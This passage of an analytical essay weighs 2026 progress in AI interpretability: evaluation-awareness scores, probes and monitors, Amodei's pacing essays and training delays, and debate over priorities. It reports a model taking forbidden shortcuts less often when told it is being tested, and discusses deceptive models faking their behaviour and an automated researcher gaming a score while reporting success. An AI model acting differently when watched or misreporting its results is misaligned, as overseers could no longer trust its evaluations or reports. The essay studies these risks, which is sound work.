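The fall from 39% to 3.1% is either a great improvement or partly a result of models recognising the test. Growing awareness alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the sandbox figure fell by more than four-fifths while the awareness figure hardly changed. But the two figures come from different tests, and a model that suspects a test no more often than before may still start to respond differently when it does.

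*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that a model may behave better when told it is being tested. The prompt described a task on which models tend to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

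This counterfactual test measured what the interpretability score leaves out. As cheema objects, the score of 43% does not show whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either, so readers of the system card can't tell how far to discount the other results. Researchers could estimate the effect from inside the model by steering it away from awareness and checking whether its behaviour gets worse. As with any steering, they would have to show that they had not changed something else.

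The 43% also depends on the accuracy of the investigator's tools. NLAs rarely stated the link between a prompt and a behaviour when Karvonen and colleagues tested them, yet a score of 6 requires a link between a belief and a choice. The comparison between models is more informative than the 43% itself if the tools make similar mistakes on each model.

### What held models back

Anthropic has given reasons for changing its risk ratings and schedules that mostly don't involve interpretability, and the models' behaviour carried more weight than any reading of their activations. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as very low. It raised the rating to low in the card for Mythos 5.1 because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and the assessment of Mythos 5.2 both kept the rating at low.

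Output filters more directly affect what customers can use. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 blocked some harmless requests because Anthropic wanted a wide margin of safety. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. That is a large improvement in ten weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic has also held back some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve.

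Other companies have also mostly used signals from inside the model for monitoring. Google uses its Gemini probes this way, and OpenAI is investigating similar monitors. A monitor can stop a harmful output even if nobody understood the model before its release. Monitors are less useful for faults that nobody has identified, and Anthropic's use of NLAs to look for surprises has an advantage there.

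### The 2027 goal and the longer bet

Writing about the urgency of interpretability in April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called a true "MRI for AI". He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, those systems would arrive at least three years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems.

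Anthropic had a nearer and more modest goal, which was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Results on the 56 test models that Sheshadri and colleagues built suggest that interpretability may be close to detecting most problems, but is far from doing so reliably. Agents with tools for inspecting the model's internals found the planted behaviour in fewer than half of their investigations, even on the easier models. Problems that nobody planted are probably harder to find. Published results would have to improve a great deal in 2027 for Anthropic to meet its goal.

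Amodei has since changed his mind about how to respond to the gap. In 2025 he wrote that nobody could stop AI progress, only steer it. He wanted more interpretability research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He thought a one- or two-year lead over China could decide whether methods for examining a model's internals were ready in time, because the United States could use some of that lead to work on interpretability. He did not want governments to require such examinations yet, because it was unclear what a law should specify.

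By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how well they can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Interpretability is still part of his plan, but he no longer relies on it to keep up with models that are improving at full speed.

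The November essay also announced a delay, which was the main news in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

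Safety research may continue during the 14 days, so auditors would have two weeks with a new model instead of one day. If Congress agreed, they would have longer than the 48 days between Anthropic's last two releases. More time with existing tools could help with diagnosis, since investigators needed time to follow a lead into the training data when they looked for the cause of the language switching. But a six-week delay would do little to bring better tools closer, because it is only 1% to 2% of the 5 to 10 years that Amodei expected the MRI to take.

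Tech Trenches doubts even that much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date, and the company decides which work counts as safety research and when it is satisfied. The post also points out that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing for investors in October, and concludes that something probably did move, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi has a more basic objection to the plan, which assumes that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He thinks the best practice Anthropic sets as an example is still badly inadequate.

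### The dispute over priorities

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards for advanced AI. The argument for that view is that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processing. Nanda accepts that behaviour can mislead, but he thinks examining a model's internals has equally serious problems, since every tool leaves errors and a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He doesn't expect either approach to become highly reliable without a breakthrough, and recommends combining several imperfect methods that make different mistakes.

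Results from 2026 support both of his reasons for pessimism. Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts when the prompt described a test, so a model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders, which examine a model's internals, did not help anyone predict the effects of edits. His recommendation to combine methods has held up better. Anthropic's filters needed much less compute when a probe and a text classifier were used together, and the explanation of the language switching drew on an NLA, edits to the prompt and a search of the training data.

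He considered monitoring written reasoning an easier gain than interpretability for the first very powerful systems. That view was easier to defend while models wrote down what they were doing, but Astra's written reasoning is already less informative. If the same is true of later models, signals from inside the model will be more useful in a combined system than he expected, even if they are no more accurate than they are now.

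Nanda's team made a similar judgement when it stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and chose problems where it could measure success. Google DeepMind's Gemini probes, which have a stated error rate for a stated task, are a good example of what such work can produce. But the probes answer a narrow question, and a team that works only on problems where it can measure success may neglect those where it can't yet, such as finding out what a model believes.

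*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for public funding of interpretability research. Its author fears that governments will soon have to choose between using powerful systems nobody understands and falling behind countries that do use them. The memo recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority in its research plan and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. It also proposes that government laboratories work with companies to attack systems meant for high-stakes use and then look inside them for the weaknesses. Agencies buying AI would favour systems that are easier to interpret and count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

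Preferring interpretable systems requires a way to rank them, which is currently difficult, according to the memo. A government buyer might well rank a model with an NLA above one without, because the descriptions are easy to read, even though they did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour. A purchasing rule based on readability could therefore favour the wrong product. Funding tests with known answers looks like a safer use of public money, and researchers outside the large companies can build such tests. Bazzani and Mossing built theirs on an open model with 8 billion parameters.

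The memo also names Hendrycks and Hiscott as sceptics, and concludes that a safety strategy needs behavioural tests and other controls as well as interpretability. Scepticism is easiest to justify towards the mechanistic programme, which tries to explain a model by working out what its parts do and how they connect. Attribution graphs are the programme's most developed product, but they still don't explain most prompts satisfactorily. In the 2026 audits, a graph helped confirm the source of the misreported answer of 491 after an NLA had supplied the idea. Graphs are useful in this supporting role, but they are far from giving developers a general account of a model to consult before release.

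### Whether AI can speed up the research

Some people hope that AI systems will soon do interpretability research themselves and close the gap. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies could use their most advanced systems to support this work. Nanda says he can't predict what very large numbers of automated researchers might achieve, and allows that they could prove his forecast wrong.

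AI already does much of the routine interpretability work, such as grouping the features in attribution graphs and running counterfactual tests. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was making AI research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 2.3. Anthropic said that using Mythos 5.2 internally did not double its speed, but thezvi thinks no one can be confident of that given METR's estimate.

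If interpretability research sped up by the same factor from the end of November 2026, Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 would move to between autumn 2028 and spring 2031. That is still after 2027, and the powerful systems would also come sooner because work on more capable models would speed up too. Automated research closes the gap only if it speeds up interpretability more than the rest of AI research. METR's estimate covers AI research as a whole, so it doesn't show whether that would happen.

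Interpretability may benefit less from automated research. Automated researchers do best when a computer can score their results quickly, as it can by running tests on code. The easiest way to score an NLA is to measure how well the activation can be rebuilt from its descriptions, but this score can improve while the descriptions become less useful to an auditor. An automated researcher that optimized for the score could therefore produce a less useful tool and report success. Claude Fable 5 failed to improve the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, even with known answers to score against.

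Someone would also have to check the automated researchers' work, as METR found when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack. A company that used one model to explain another would need people, or tests with known answers, to determine whether the explanations were correct or merely persuasive. This checking would take up some of the time automation saved.
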